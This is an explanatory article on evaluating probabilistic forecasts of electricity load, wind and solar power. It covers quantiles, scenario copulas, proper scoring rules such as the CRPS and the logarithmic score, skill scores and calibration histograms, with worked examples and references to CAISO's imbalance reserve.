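# Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of electricity load, wind and solar output: scores, calibration and decision value

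## What is being judged: distributions, quantiles and scenarios

A probabilistic forecast of electricity load (the power customers draw from the grid), wind output or solar output assigns probabilities to the levels it may reach. A point forecast gives a single number for each hour. All three quantities are uncertain a day ahead because they depend on the weather, which affects wind and solar output directly and load through heating and cooling. Many decisions must still be made before the outcome is known. The owner of a wind farm usually sells tomorrow's energy today, and a grid operator decides today which power plants to run tomorrow. Both will misjudge the outcome by some amount, and the sensible decision depends on the possible size and direction of the error.

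*Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions* (Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski, 2026) describes the main users of probabilistic forecasts. Grid operators set reserves, the spare capacity they keep ready for surprises. Producers and traders try to limit their imbalance, the difference between the energy they sold in advance and the energy they deliver. Battery owners plan when to charge and discharge, and transmission operators look for lines that may overload.

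Adoption has still been slow. Bessa, Möhrlen and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts*, found that utilities still relied mainly on point forecasts, and that one of the main barriers to change was poor understanding of the alternatives. In slides from about 2021, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid and wholesale market for most of the state, said its market clears on single-valued inputs and uses separate products to account for uncertainty. A new product of this kind, the imbalance reserve, went live on 1 May 2026, according to CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026). It is flexible capacity that the market buys a day ahead to cover the gap between day-ahead forecasts and real-time conditions.

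### The forms a forecast takes

Let Y be the output of one wind farm in one hour. The fullest forecast of Y is its cumulative distribution function F(y), the probability that output will be y or less. Where F is smooth, its slope is the density, which is highest around the most likely values. F is called a marginal distribution because it describes a single hour at a single site on its own.

The quantile q(α) = F⁻¹(α), the inverse of the cumulative distribution function F, is the level that output stays below with probability α. Pinson, Papaefthymiou and colleagues (2009), in *From Probabilistic Forecasts to Statistical Scenarios of Short-term Wind Power Production*, treat the quantile as the basic quantity because a long enough list of quantiles can describe any distribution. For a 21 MW wind farm in Denmark, they used nineteen quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points,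 and fixed the ends of the distribution at zero and full capacity.

A forecast interval is the range between two quantiles. By convention, equal probability lies below and above it, so an 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. Bessa and colleagues warn against confusing a forecast interval, which is meant to contain the outcome itself, with a confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about an estimated statistic such as a mean.

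CAISO, California's grid operator, sets its imbalance reserve requirements from two quantiles of the forecast error of net load, which is load minus wind and solar output. A question-and-answer sheet from the Energy Systems Integration Group, ESIG (2024), describes the original plan to estimate the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles for every hour by regression on past errors and use them as the downward and upward requirements. By the launch, CAISO had moved to the 10% and 90% quantiles. Each requirement should then suffice 90% of the time, which is the coverage target in CAISO's *Forecasting Forum* (2026), and the two quantiles form an 80% interval.

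The choice of quantiles affects cost. In a filing published alongside the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group* (2026), the Public Advocates Office at California's utilities regulator roughly estimated the daily cost in CAISO's area, using a trial market run for one day in March 2026. The estimates were about $46,000 for the 25% and 75% quantiles, $182,000 for the 10% and 90% quantiles, and $440,000 for the original pair. One day is weak evidence, and CAISO has objected that such estimates ignore what it already pays for similar services under other headings.

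Unlike the forms described so far, which treat each hour separately, an ensemble links the hours together. A weather centre runs its numerical model many times, with small changes to the starting conditions or the model's physics, and a forecaster converts the wind speeds from each run into power. Each member is therefore one physically coherent course of the coming days, but the spread of the members can still be too narrow. Bessa and colleagues show a wind farm in northern Spain where 75 members, converted from wind speeds at a height of 10 metres, missed part of what happened, while 300 series drawn from four heights covered it. They caution that this is a single case.

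A scenario, or trajectory, is one possible joint outcome across several hours, sites or both, and a scenario set is a collection of them drawn from the forecast distribution. Ensemble members can serve as scenarios, but a statistical model can also produce scenarios without a weather ensemble. Researchers use these terms loosely, and Bessa and colleagues, for example, apply "ensemble" to both.

One can also derive a simultaneous interval from scenarios, a band that should contain all the observed values over a period with a stated probability. It has to be wider than separate hourly intervals with the same probability. If errors in different hours were independent, a day's output would stay inside all 24 of its 90% hourly intervals with probability 0.9²⁴, or about 8%.

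Scenarios are easy to convert into hourly quantile forecasts. When the M members' values for an hour are sorted, the value of rank r serves as the quantile at level r/(M+1). Sorting discards the record of which member each value came from, and that record cannot be recovered from the hourly quantiles alone.

### Two hours at one wind farm

For example, a 100 MW wind farm will produce either 20 MW or 80 MW in each of two hours, with equal probability. One forecaster issues set A, with two equally likely scenarios, (20, 20) and (80, 80). Another issues set B, with (20, 80) and (80, 20), also equally likely.

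Sets A and B have the same mean of 50 MW and the same quantiles in each hour, but they differ in total energy over the two hours. The total in set A is either 40 or 160 MWh, each with probability one half, while in set B it is always 100 MWh. A third forecaster who drew each hour independently from the same hourly distributions would get all four combinations, with totals of 40, 100 and 160 MWh at probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter.

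Suppose the owner has promised a steady 50 MW and has a 60 MWh battery that is half full and has negligible losses. Under set B, the battery stores 30 MWh in one hour and returns 30 MWh in the other, so the owner keeps the promise. Under set A, the battery is either empty or full after the first hour and cannot correct the shortfall or surplus in the second. The ranking may reverse for the grid operator, because other plants must change their output by 60 MW between the two hours under set B but can keep it constant under set A.

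The example also shows why quantiles do not add. The 10% quantile is 20 MW in each hour, and the two sum to 40 MWh. That is the 10% quantile of the total in set A, but in set B the total never falls below 100 MWh.

### Building scenarios from hourly distributions

A and B differ in their dependence structure, which can be described by a copula. By Sklar's theorem (1959), any joint distribution function can be written as F(y₁, …, y_d) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_d(y_d)), where F₁ to F_d are the marginal distributions. The copula C is itself a joint distribution of d variables, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A forecaster can therefore model each hour separately and add the dependence afterwards.

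Pinson and colleagues did this for the Danish farm, with hourly forecasts up to 43 hours ahead from March 2001 to April 2003. Their method first learns the dependence from past errors. For each past forecast they computed u = F(y), the probability that the forecast had placed below the output y that then occurred. If the hourly forecasts are reliable, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, turns each u into a number x = Φ⁻¹(u) that follows a bell curve. The 43 values of x from one forecast form a vector, and the method assumes that such vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, so that a single covariance matrix Σ summarises how errors at different lead times move together. The matrix adapts as new data arrive, through the update

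Σ_new = λ Σ_old + (1 − λ) x xᵀ,

with λ = 0.995, which gives the matrix a memory of roughly the last 200 hourly observations. A final rescaling keeps the diagonal at 1.

New scenarios then take three steps:

1. Draw a random vector x from the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ.
2. Convert each component back to a probability, u = Φ(x).
3. Read off the output with that probability from the hour's own forecast, y = F⁻¹(u).

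Repeating the steps gives as many scenarios as the user wants. Pinson and colleagues drew 50 for illustration and 10,000 for their tests.

In the two-hour example, the recipe gives 20 MW when u is below one half and 80 MW otherwise. The correlation between the two components of x does not affect the hourly distributions, only how the hours combine. A correlation of 1 produces set A, −1 produces set B, and 0 produces all four combinations with equal probability. With a correlation of 0.5, two thirds of the scenarios have the same output in both hours.

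This construction is a Gaussian copula, the simplest choice, and its assumptions can fail. A fixed matrix would have missed a change at the Danish farm, where the errors between 12 and 32 hours ahead were strongly correlated after 300 hours of data, but that pattern had gone after 2,500 hours. Other methods copy the dependence from elsewhere instead of fitting it. One reorders the hourly values to match the ranking of the members in a weather ensemble, and another, the Schaake shuffle, matches the ranking in past observations.

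The size of the problem is a further difficulty. Zhang, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2024) note in *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* that a typical task, with hundreds of generators and dozens of hours, can involve correlation matrices with hundreds of millions of entries. They built scenarios for the central United States grid, covering 6 load zones, 286 wind farms and 376 solar farms.

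Pinson and colleagues checked whether about 5% of their scenarios fell between each pair of neighbouring quantiles, and the shares were close to that. Sets A and B would pass such a test equally well, since it compares the scenarios with the hourly forecasts and does not test Σ. Pinson and Girard (2012), in *Evaluating the quality of scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, observed that verification almost always went no further than this kind of check. They proposed tools for testing the dependence over time.

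### What is particular to wind, solar and load

Wind output cannot fall below zero or rise above the farm's rated power, and it is at or near those limits for many hours because of how turbines respond to wind. A turbine produces nothing in a light breeze. Its output rises steeply in moderate winds and stays flat at rated power in strong ones, and the turbine shuts down in a storm. A symmetrical bell curve around the point forecast therefore describes the uncertainty badly. Bessa and colleagues list better candidates, such as the beta distribution, which has limits at both ends, or a mixture that puts some probability on exactly zero and exactly full power. When a distribution puts probability on exactly zero, several of the lower quantiles may equal zero.

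The shape of the forecast distribution also changes within a day. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski show this with a noon forecast for a Texas wind farm, using simulated data. The distribution for 1 pm is roughly bell-shaped, the one for 4 pm is lopsided with a lump at zero, and the one for 8 pm is almost flat across the whole range. They build their scenarios by blending the recorded courses of similar days with the corresponding day-ahead forecasts. The scenarios therefore stay within the limits and reproduce long spells of no wind, which a fitted copula may struggle to do.

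Solar output is zero at night, and on a clear day it can be computed from the position of the sun. Most of the uncertainty comes from how much clouds reduce it. The range of plausible outputs therefore widens after sunrise, is widest around midday and narrows to zero by dusk. Including night hours in an average score makes every forecaster look better, because there is nothing to forecast at night.

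Load has no such lumps. It varies with the temperature, the season, the hour and whether it is a weekday or weekend. Forecasters know these patterns well, and the average error of the day-ahead demand forecasts in CAISO's new market has been near 2.3% since May 2026. But solar panels on customers' premises, about 11,000 MW of them in California in late 2021, reduce the load that the grid operator sees, so load forecasts must also account for cloud cover. Demand from very large new customers may not follow the weather or the calendar. CAISO also warns that models trained on earlier years, when load was lower, tend to forecast too little as demand grows.

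A grid operator has to balance load, wind and solar together. *Recreating Mosaic Requirement for Imbalance Reserves With Data Available in OASIS* (CAISO, 2025) describes how CAISO estimates its reserve requirement in two stages. CAISO first runs quantile regressions for load, solar and wind, then uses the results in a further regression for net load. Adding the three separate quantiles would give the correct net-load quantile only if the errors always occurred together in the worst combination.

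### Consistency, quality and value

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. He defined consistency as the agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, quality as the agreement between forecasts and observations, and value as the benefit decision makers gain from using the forecasts.

Consistency is the hardest to observe from outside. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who adopted the scheme in a verification study, wrote that they could say nothing about it. A forecaster who believes in set A but issues two independent hourly distributions, because the customer's software accepts nothing else, is inconsistent, but nobody else can tell. Proper scoring rules help indirectly, because forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

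A forecast's quality can be assessed with statistics alone, but its value depends on who uses it and what alternative it is compared with. A forecast of zero solar output at midnight has perfect quality but no value, because everyone already knows the output will be zero.

Quality and value can also diverge for a less trivial reason. Suppose set A is the truth and a forecaster issues set B. A trader who sells each hour separately, and whose gains and losses add up, loses nothing on average because the hourly distributions are right. But the battery owner who relied on a total of 100 MWh will break the promise every time. Murphy noted that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality improves if a single measure is used to represent all aspects of quality. A score computed hour by hour is such a measure, and it rates A and B the same.

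## Scoring the forecast for a single hour

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a single number. Let S(F, y) be the score of the forecast distribution F when a wind farm produces y MW. Lower scores are better. The score for one hour depends heavily on luck, so evaluators average over many hours and prefer the forecaster with the lower average.

Suppose the output follows a distribution G. A forecaster who issues F can expect the score S(F, G), the average of S(F, y) over outcomes y drawn from G. The score is proper if S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G, so that no forecast scores better on average than G itself. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster could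 not exploit. John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956.

### Why an improper score pays for misreporting

A forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that a wind farm will produce more than 50 MW in a certain hour. She reports a probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An obvious score is the distance between the two, |p − y|. Her expected score is then

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p,

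which keeps falling as p rises. Her best report is therefore 100%, with an expected score of 0.30. The honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.42.

The Brier score squares the distance, (p − y)². Her expected score becomes

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²,

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Honesty now gives 0.21 and a report of 100% gives 0.30. Squaring makes each further step towards certainty more expensive in the cases where the event fails to happen, and at 70% the extra expense exactly cancels the gain.

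Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, showed how far an improper score can mislead on real data. They used 16,015 records of two-day-ahead forecasts of sea-level air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, from a five-member weather ensemble. The members were too close together, with a typical spread of only 2.13 millibars, while the typical error of their mean was 3.30. They replaced each ensemble with a bell curve whose standard deviation was r times the ensemble's, and looked for the r with the best average score. Under every proper score, the best r was above 1, which correctly widens the forecasts. Under an improper score that equals the forecast density at the outcome, the best r was 0.05, which narrows each forecast almost to a single value.

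Trading profit can also be an improper score. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) analyses a strategy that several earlier studies used to rank electricity price forecasts. A battery owner offers to buy at up to a high quantile of the forecast price in a cheap hour, and to sell at no less than a low quantile in an expensive hour. A forecaster who exaggerates the uncertainty raises the buying limit and lowers the selling limit, so more trades go through. Profit per trade falls, but total profit can still be higher than with the true distribution.

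### Scores for quantiles and intervals

Pinball loss is the score for a single quantile. If the forecaster states q as the quantile at level α, the loss is

- α(y − q) when the outcome y is at or above q,
- (1 − α)(q − y) when y is below q.

CAISO's upward reserve requirement, for example, is a 90% quantile of the net-load error. If the actual error exceeds the requirement by 100 MW, the pinball loss is 90 MW, and if it falls 100 MW below, the loss is 10 MW. (A user for whom shortage costs nine times as much as surplus can read these numbers as money.)

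The unequal rates make the true quantile the best report. Raising q by 1 MW adds 1 − α to the loss when the outcome is below q, which happens with probability G(q), and subtracts α when it is above. The two effects balance on average when (1 − α)G(q) = α(1 − G(q)), or G(q) = α. At α = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the best report is the median.

The interval score, or Winkler score, judges two quantiles together. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it equals

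(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u,

and just the width u − l if the outcome falls inside. An 80% interval from 20 to 80 MW scores 60 MW if it contains the outcome. If the farm produces 90 MW, the score is 60 + 10 × 10 = 160 MW. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the two pinball losses, so it is proper for the same reason they are.

Choosing the narrowest interval that has the right coverage, instead of the one with the best interval score, can favor a worse forecast. Gneiting and Raftery tested this on an artificial process whose variability changes over time, with 100,000 forecasts of each kind. The true 95% interval covered 95.01% of outcomes with an average width of 4.00. A rival interval designed to be as narrow as possible covered 94.98% with an average width of 3.79, so it looks slightly better on coverage and width together. But it is narrower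 because it shrinks to a single point when uncertainty is highest, and it misses badly there. Its interval score was worse, at 10.64 compared with 9.55 for the true interval.

### Scores for a whole distribution

The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is the observed value. The score is low when the forecast density at y is high. Changing the unit from MW to kW adds the same constant to every forecaster's score, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

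The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works with the cumulative distribution function. One can write it in three equal ways:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

= 2 ∫₀¹ PL_α(F⁻¹(α), y) dα

= E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

In the first line, 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the output was x or less and 0 otherwise. Each threshold x defines a yes-or-no event with forecast probability F(x), and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds. The second line adds up the pinball losses PL_α over all quantile levels and doubles the total. The average pinball loss over many evenly spaced levels is therefore about half the CRPS, which matters when comparing figures from different publications. In the third line, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The score is the expected distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the expected distance between two draws. Without the second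 term, a forecaster would get the best expected score by putting all the probability on the median, which would hide the uncertainty.

The third form is the easiest to compute by hand. If a forecast has three equally likely scenarios of 20, 40 and 60 MW and the farm produces 50 MW, the distances to the outcome are 30, 10 and 10 MW, which average 16.67 MW. The distances between the nine ordered pairs of scenarios, including each scenario paired with itself, add up to 160 MW. Their average is 17.78 MW, and half of that is 8.89 MW. The CRPS is 16.67 − 8.89 = 7.78 MW.

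The first form gives the same result. F equals 1/3 from 20 to 40 MW and 2/3 from 40 to 60 MW, and the outcome's step function rises from 0 to 1 at 50 MW. Integrating the squared difference gives (1/3)² × 20 + (2/3)² × 10 + (1/3)² × 10 = 7.78 MW. In the pinball form, the three scenarios contribute 1.67, 1.67 and 0.56 MW to the integral, and doubling the total of 3.89 MW gives 7.78 MW.

A more confident forecaster issues scenarios of 38, 40 and 42 MW. Their average distance to the outcome is only 10 MW, but the deduction for spread is just 0.89 MW, so the CRPS is 9.11 MW. The wider set scores better, although its scenarios were further from the outcome on average. Had the farm produced 40 MW, the narrow set would have scored better, with a CRPS of 0.44 MW against 4.44 MW. A point forecast of 40 MW has no spread to deduct, so its CRPS is the absolute error, which is 10 MW when the farm produces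 50 MW. Point and probabilistic forecasts can therefore be compared on the same scale, in MW.

This convenience has made the CRPS popular in energy forecasting. *Verification of solar irradiance probabilistic forecasts* (2019) suggests it may become the standard for solar power, and *Comparison of statistical post-processing methods for probabilistic NWP forecasts of solar radiation* (2019) uses the same finite-sum formula as the hand calculation. When the scenarios are a small sample from a larger distribution, the formula gives a score that is slightly too high on average, but evaluators can correct this bias.

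### What lies behind an average score

Even a perfect forecaster gets a positive CRPS, because the outcome remains uncertain. For any proper score, the expected score splits into two parts,

S(F, G) = H(G) + d(F, G).

The entropy H(G) = S(G, G) is the expected score when the forecast is the true distribution G, and no forecaster can reduce it. The divergence d(F, G) is the extra expected penalty for issuing F instead of G. A score is proper exactly when its divergence is never negative. In the Brier example above, the entropy was 0.21 and the divergence was (p − 0.7)².

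| Score | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, true probability q, reported p | q(1 − q) | (p − q)² |
| Pinball, true quantile q, reported r | expected loss at q | ∫ (G(x) − α) dx from q to r |
| Logarithmic, true density g, reported f | −∫ g log g dx | ∫ g log(g/f) dx |
| CRPS | ∫ G(1 − G) dx | ∫ (F − G)² dx |

The 100 MW wind farm that produces either 20 or 80 MW with equal probability has a CRPS entropy of ¼ × 60 = 15 MW. Always forecasting 50 MW adds a divergence of 15 MW, for an expected CRPS of 30 MW. Scenario sets A and B both reach the minimum expected CRPS of 15 MW in each hour.

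In practice nobody knows G, so evaluators estimate a similar split from the data. Murphy introduced it for the Brier score in 1973. Suppose a forecaster gives a 80% chance of high output in ten hours, and it occurs in six of them. In ten other hours she gives 20%, and it occurs in two. Her mean Brier score is 0.22. If one replaces her 80% with the observed 60% and keeps the 20%, which was right, the score falls to 0.20. The difference of 0.02 is her miscalibration. A forecaster who gave the overall frequency of 40% every time would score 0.24, which is the uncertainty. The recalibrated forecasts beat that by 0.04, and this is the discrimination, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Together,

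mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty = 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

Separating miscalibration from poor discrimination helps a forecaster decide what to fix. Adjusting the stated probabilities can remove miscalibration, but improving discrimination usually requires better information, such as a better weather model.

Extending the split to the CRPS is harder because two forecast distributions are almost never identical. Grouping identical forecasts leaves one hour in each group, so the "recalibrated" forecast is the outcome itself and its score is zero. Another common method, proposed by Hersbach in 2000, can produce negative components. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) recalibrate all the forecasts together, with the constraint that when a forecast shifts towards higher output, its recalibrated version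 must not shift towards lower output. Their three components are never negative and are calculated from each distribution as a whole instead of one threshold or quantile at a time.

### The logarithmic score compared with the CRPS

The logarithmic score depends only on the forecast density at the outcome, and under regularity conditions it is essentially the only proper score with this property. It gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome, whereas the CRPS penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. Gneiting and Raftery consider this sensitivity to distance especially desirable when a forecast has several peaks, as wind forecasts often do.

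The logarithmic score and the CRPS differ most in the tails. Suppose two forecasters both centre a bell curve on 50 MW, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 MW, and the farm produces 80 MW. The logarithmic scores are 20.5 for the narrow forecast and 7.7 for the wide one, a very large difference on this scale. The CRPS values are much closer, at 27.2 and 24.4 MW. The CRPS mostly reflects the 30 MW error that both forecasts share, while the logarithmic score mostly reflects how improbable each forecast made the outcome.

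The logarithmic score is infinite if a forecaster gave the outcome a density of zero, and one such hour makes a whole year's average infinite. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, summarise the long dispute over this property. Supporters think it makes forecasters consider every possible event, while critics object that forecasters have to assign tiny, rather arbitrary probabilities just to avoid the penalty. A user who worries mainly about a rare shortage may welcome the severe penalty, but evaluators can also use the CRPS and give extra weight to the outcomes that matter most.

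The logarithmic score also needs a density, which neither an ensemble of scenarios nor a list of quantiles provides. Someone first has to smooth the scenarios or interpolate between the quantiles, and the score then depends partly on how they do it. The CRPS can be computed directly from the scenarios.

Wind power adds a further problem because output is often exactly zero. A forecaster can put 10% of the probability into a spike 0.001 MW wide at zero. The density there is 100 per MW, so the logarithmic score in a calm hour is −4.6. Narrowing the spike to a millionth of a MW improves the score to −11.5 without adding any information, and narrowing it further can improve the score without limit. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting challenge in which some target values were discrete. The remedy is to score exactly zero by its probability and all other values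 by their density, using the same convention for every forecaster. The CRPS does not need this convention because it can handle a jump in F at zero.

### When proper scores disagree

A proper score gives the true distribution the best result on average. In practice, though, all forecasts are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

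For example, suppose the true distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and two forecasters issue bell curves that get the mean right but misjudge the spread by a factor of two.

| Standard deviation in the forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW (the truth) | 5.64 MW | 3.72 |
| 5 MW | 6.10 MW | 4.53 |
| 20 MW | 6.56 MW | 4.04 |

Both scores put the truth first. The overconfident forecaster comes second under the CRPS and last under the logarithmic score.

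Buchweitz and colleagues proved that for the CRPS this holds well beyond bell curves. The result follows from the score's divergence, ∫ (F − G)² dx, which stays the same if the forecast and the truth are swapped. Forecasting a scale of 20 MW when the true scale is 10 MW therefore incurs the same penalty as forecasting 10 MW when the truth is 20 MW. Doubling all values doubles the divergence, so this penalty is twice the one for forecasting 5 MW when the truth is 10 MW. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the penalty for overstating its scale by some factor is that factor times the penalty for understating it by the same factor. For the logarithmic score, the direction depends on the family of distributions. It penalizes too much spread less than too little for normal, Laplace and Weibull distributions, among others, but more for the inverse gamma distribution.

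They found the same tendency in real forecasts, although none were energy forecasts. Among ten leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths in the United States, the four with the widest distributions ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS. The four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. The leading entries in a retail sales competition showed a similar pattern. The air pressure study is also consistent with this tendency, since the best factor for widening the ensemble was 2.41 under the logarithmic score and only 1.62 under the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery attributed the larger factor to a few cases in which the ensemble had almost no spread.

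The CRPS penalises overconfident forecasts less than underconfident ones, and the difference grows with the error in the spread. If one forecaster overestimates the spread by a factor of 1.1 and another underestimates it by the same factor, their penalties differ by only 10%, and both are small. With a factor of two, the underconfident forecaster's penalty is double the other's. Raw weather ensembles are often too narrow, so they are the most likely to benefit from this asymmetry.

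The asymmetry also weakens the usual claim that proper scores reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster knows the past distribution exactly but suspects that its spread has since changed by an unknown factor, and is equally likely to have grown or shrunk. Buchweitz and colleagues show that she can generally expect a better score by reporting a somewhat wider or narrower version of the past distribution, depending on the score and the distribution's shape. The score is still proper because her honest forecast would be a blend over all the possible spreads, but she, like most forecasters, does not know the weights for that blend.

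### Skill scores and the choice of reference

A mean CRPS of 4 MW may be excellent for a large offshore wind farm and poor for a small solar plant. A skill score makes the figure easier to interpret by comparing it with the score of a simple reference forecast over the same hours:

skill = 1 − (mean score of the forecast) / (mean score of the reference).

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the reference, and negative for a worse one. It is the only measure here for which higher is better. The formula suits scores whose best possible value is zero, such as the Brier score and the CRPS, but not the logarithmic score of a density, which has no lower limit.

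The result depends heavily on the reference. If the reference scores 8 MW, a forecast with a CRPS of 4 MW has a skill of 50%. Against a reference that scores 5 MW, the same forecast has a skill of 20%. There are three common choices:

- Climatology is the distribution of past outcomes, preferably for the same hour and season. It is well calibrated by construction but usually wide, and it is the same however far ahead one forecasts.
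- Persistence assumes that present conditions continue. A probabilistic version adds the spread of past changes, or uses recent days' values at the same hour as scenarios. It is hard to beat a few minutes ahead and usually easy to beat a day ahead.
- Clear-sky-based references, for solar output, first divide each measurement by what a cloudless sky would have given. If a plant produces 30 MW at 9 am when a clear sky would give 40, the ratio is 0.75. With a clear-sky value of 80 MW at noon, persistence of the ratio predicts 60 MW. Persistence of the output itself would predict 30 MW and miss the sunrise. One can also apply the whole past distribution of ratios, which gives a clear-sky-based climatology.

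Solar studies measure skill against different reference forecasts. The 2019 comparison of post-processing methods used the climatology of its own sample, while *FarSky* (2026), a study of solar forecasts within the hour, used a climatological reference called CSD-Clim. Skill percentages from studies with different references are not comparable, even if both use the CRPS. Night hours can also distort the skill percentage. They leave it unchanged if the forecast and the reference both predict zero, but a climatology that pools all hours of the day predicts sunshine at night, so almost any forecast looks skilful by comparison.

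Skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the reference's score also depends on the outcome. Suppose the reference gives an event a probability of 20%. Its Brier score is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. If the evaluator computes skill for that hour alone, a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% maximizes their expected skill score by reporting about 6%, because dividing by the reference's score gives a squared error sixteen times as much weight when the event does not happen. Evaluators should therefore average the scores before dividing, as the formula above does. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting then becomes negligible for the Brier score as the number of independent forecasts grows. However, neighbouring hours share the same weather, so a month of hourly forecasts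 contains far fewer than 720 independent ones.

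## Calibration, coverage and sharpness hour by hour

The miscalibration part of a mean score measures how much miscalibration worsens the score, but it does not identify the fault, such as distributions that are too narrow, too wide or centred too low. Evaluators therefore also check calibration directly, alongside sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a forecaster should make the distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can achieve it by issuing narrow distributions. It counts in a forecaster's favour only if the distributions are also calibrated, which evaluators have to check against outcomes.

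### The PIT histogram and the rank histogram

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the value u = F(y) from the scenario method of Pinson and colleagues. If the forecast is a bell curve centred on 50 MW with a standard deviation of 10 MW, an output of 60 MW has a PIT of 0.84 and an output of 40 MW has a PIT of 0.16. When the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the PIT values fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. To check this, an evaluator computes the PIT for every hour, sorts the values into ten or twenty bins of equal width and plots the share in each bin.

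Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2018), in *Verification*, illustrate the typical faults with 100,000 simulated outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For their examples, the expected shares in the outermost of ten bins are as follows.

| Forecast | Lowest bin | Highest bin | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation 0.75 | 16.8% | 16.8% | U |
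| Standard deviation 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Mean 0.5 | 21.7% | 3.7% | Slope down to the right |

A U shape means too many outcomes landed in the tails, usually because the forecasts were too narrow. A hump means the forecasts were too wide, a downward slope that they were too high, and an upward slope that they were too low. The histogram also shows the coverage of the central intervals. The 80% interval spans the eight middle bins, which hold 66% of outcomes for the narrow forecast and 99% for the wide one.

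The rank histogram serves the same purpose for an ensemble or a scenario set. The evaluator places the outcome among the M forecast values for that hour and records its rank, from 1 to M + 1. With scenarios of 20, 40 and 60 MW and an output of 50 MW, the outcome has rank 3 of 4. If the outcome behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the forecast values, every rank is equally likely. The histogram's shapes have the same meaning as before. With few observations, it helps to merge neighbouring ranks into wider bins.

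A U shape can also come from conditional bias, such as forecasts that are too high in some conditions and too low in others, as Hamill (2001) showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. Widening the ensemble would not correct this bias. Measurement errors can distort the shape too.

### Output at exactly zero or full capacity

The PIT needs an adjustment when a forecast puts probability on a single value. Suppose a forecaster gives a wind farm a 15% chance of producing exactly zero. F(0) is then 0.15, so every hour of zero output with this forecast would get a PIT of 0.15. The histogram would show a spike at 0.15 and a gap below it, even if the 15% was right.

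The remedy is to spread such values at random over the jump in F. The randomised PIT is

F(y−) + V (F(y) − F(y−)),

where F(y−) is the probability of an output strictly below y and V is a random number between 0 and 1. In the calm hour, the PIT becomes a random draw between 0 and 0.15. If the forecast puts 5% on full capacity and the farm reaches it, the draw lies between 0.95 and 1. For rank histograms, evaluators break ties at random in the same way.

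Randomising the PIT needs care with solar output at night. Forecast and outcome are both zero, so F jumps from 0 to 1 and the randomised PIT values are just uniform random draws, which give a flat histogram by construction. If the narrow forecast from the table, with 16.8% in each outer bin, describes the daylight hours and half of all hours are dark, the pooled histogram shows only 13.4% in each outer bin. Night hours can also hide poor coverage. With the same split, an 80% interval that always covers the outcome at night can reach 80% overall while covering only 60% of daylight hours.

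### Reliability diagrams for quantiles

A quantile reliability diagram plots the share of outcomes at or below the forecast quantile against the quantile's level α. It is the cumulative form of the PIT histogram. If the forecasts are calibrated, the curve lies on the diagonal. For the narrow forecast in the table, 16.8% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and 83.2% below the 90% quantile, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it.

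*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) describes a more demanding diagram, drawn for one quantile level at a time, that shows whether a user can take the stated number of megawatts at face value. The horizontal axis shows the forecast quantile, and the vertical axis shows the quantile, at the same level, of the outcomes that followed such forecasts. If a forecaster states a 90% quantile of 60 MW on many occasions, and 90% of the outcomes on those occasions are below 70 MW, the point lies at (60, 70) and the forecast is too low.

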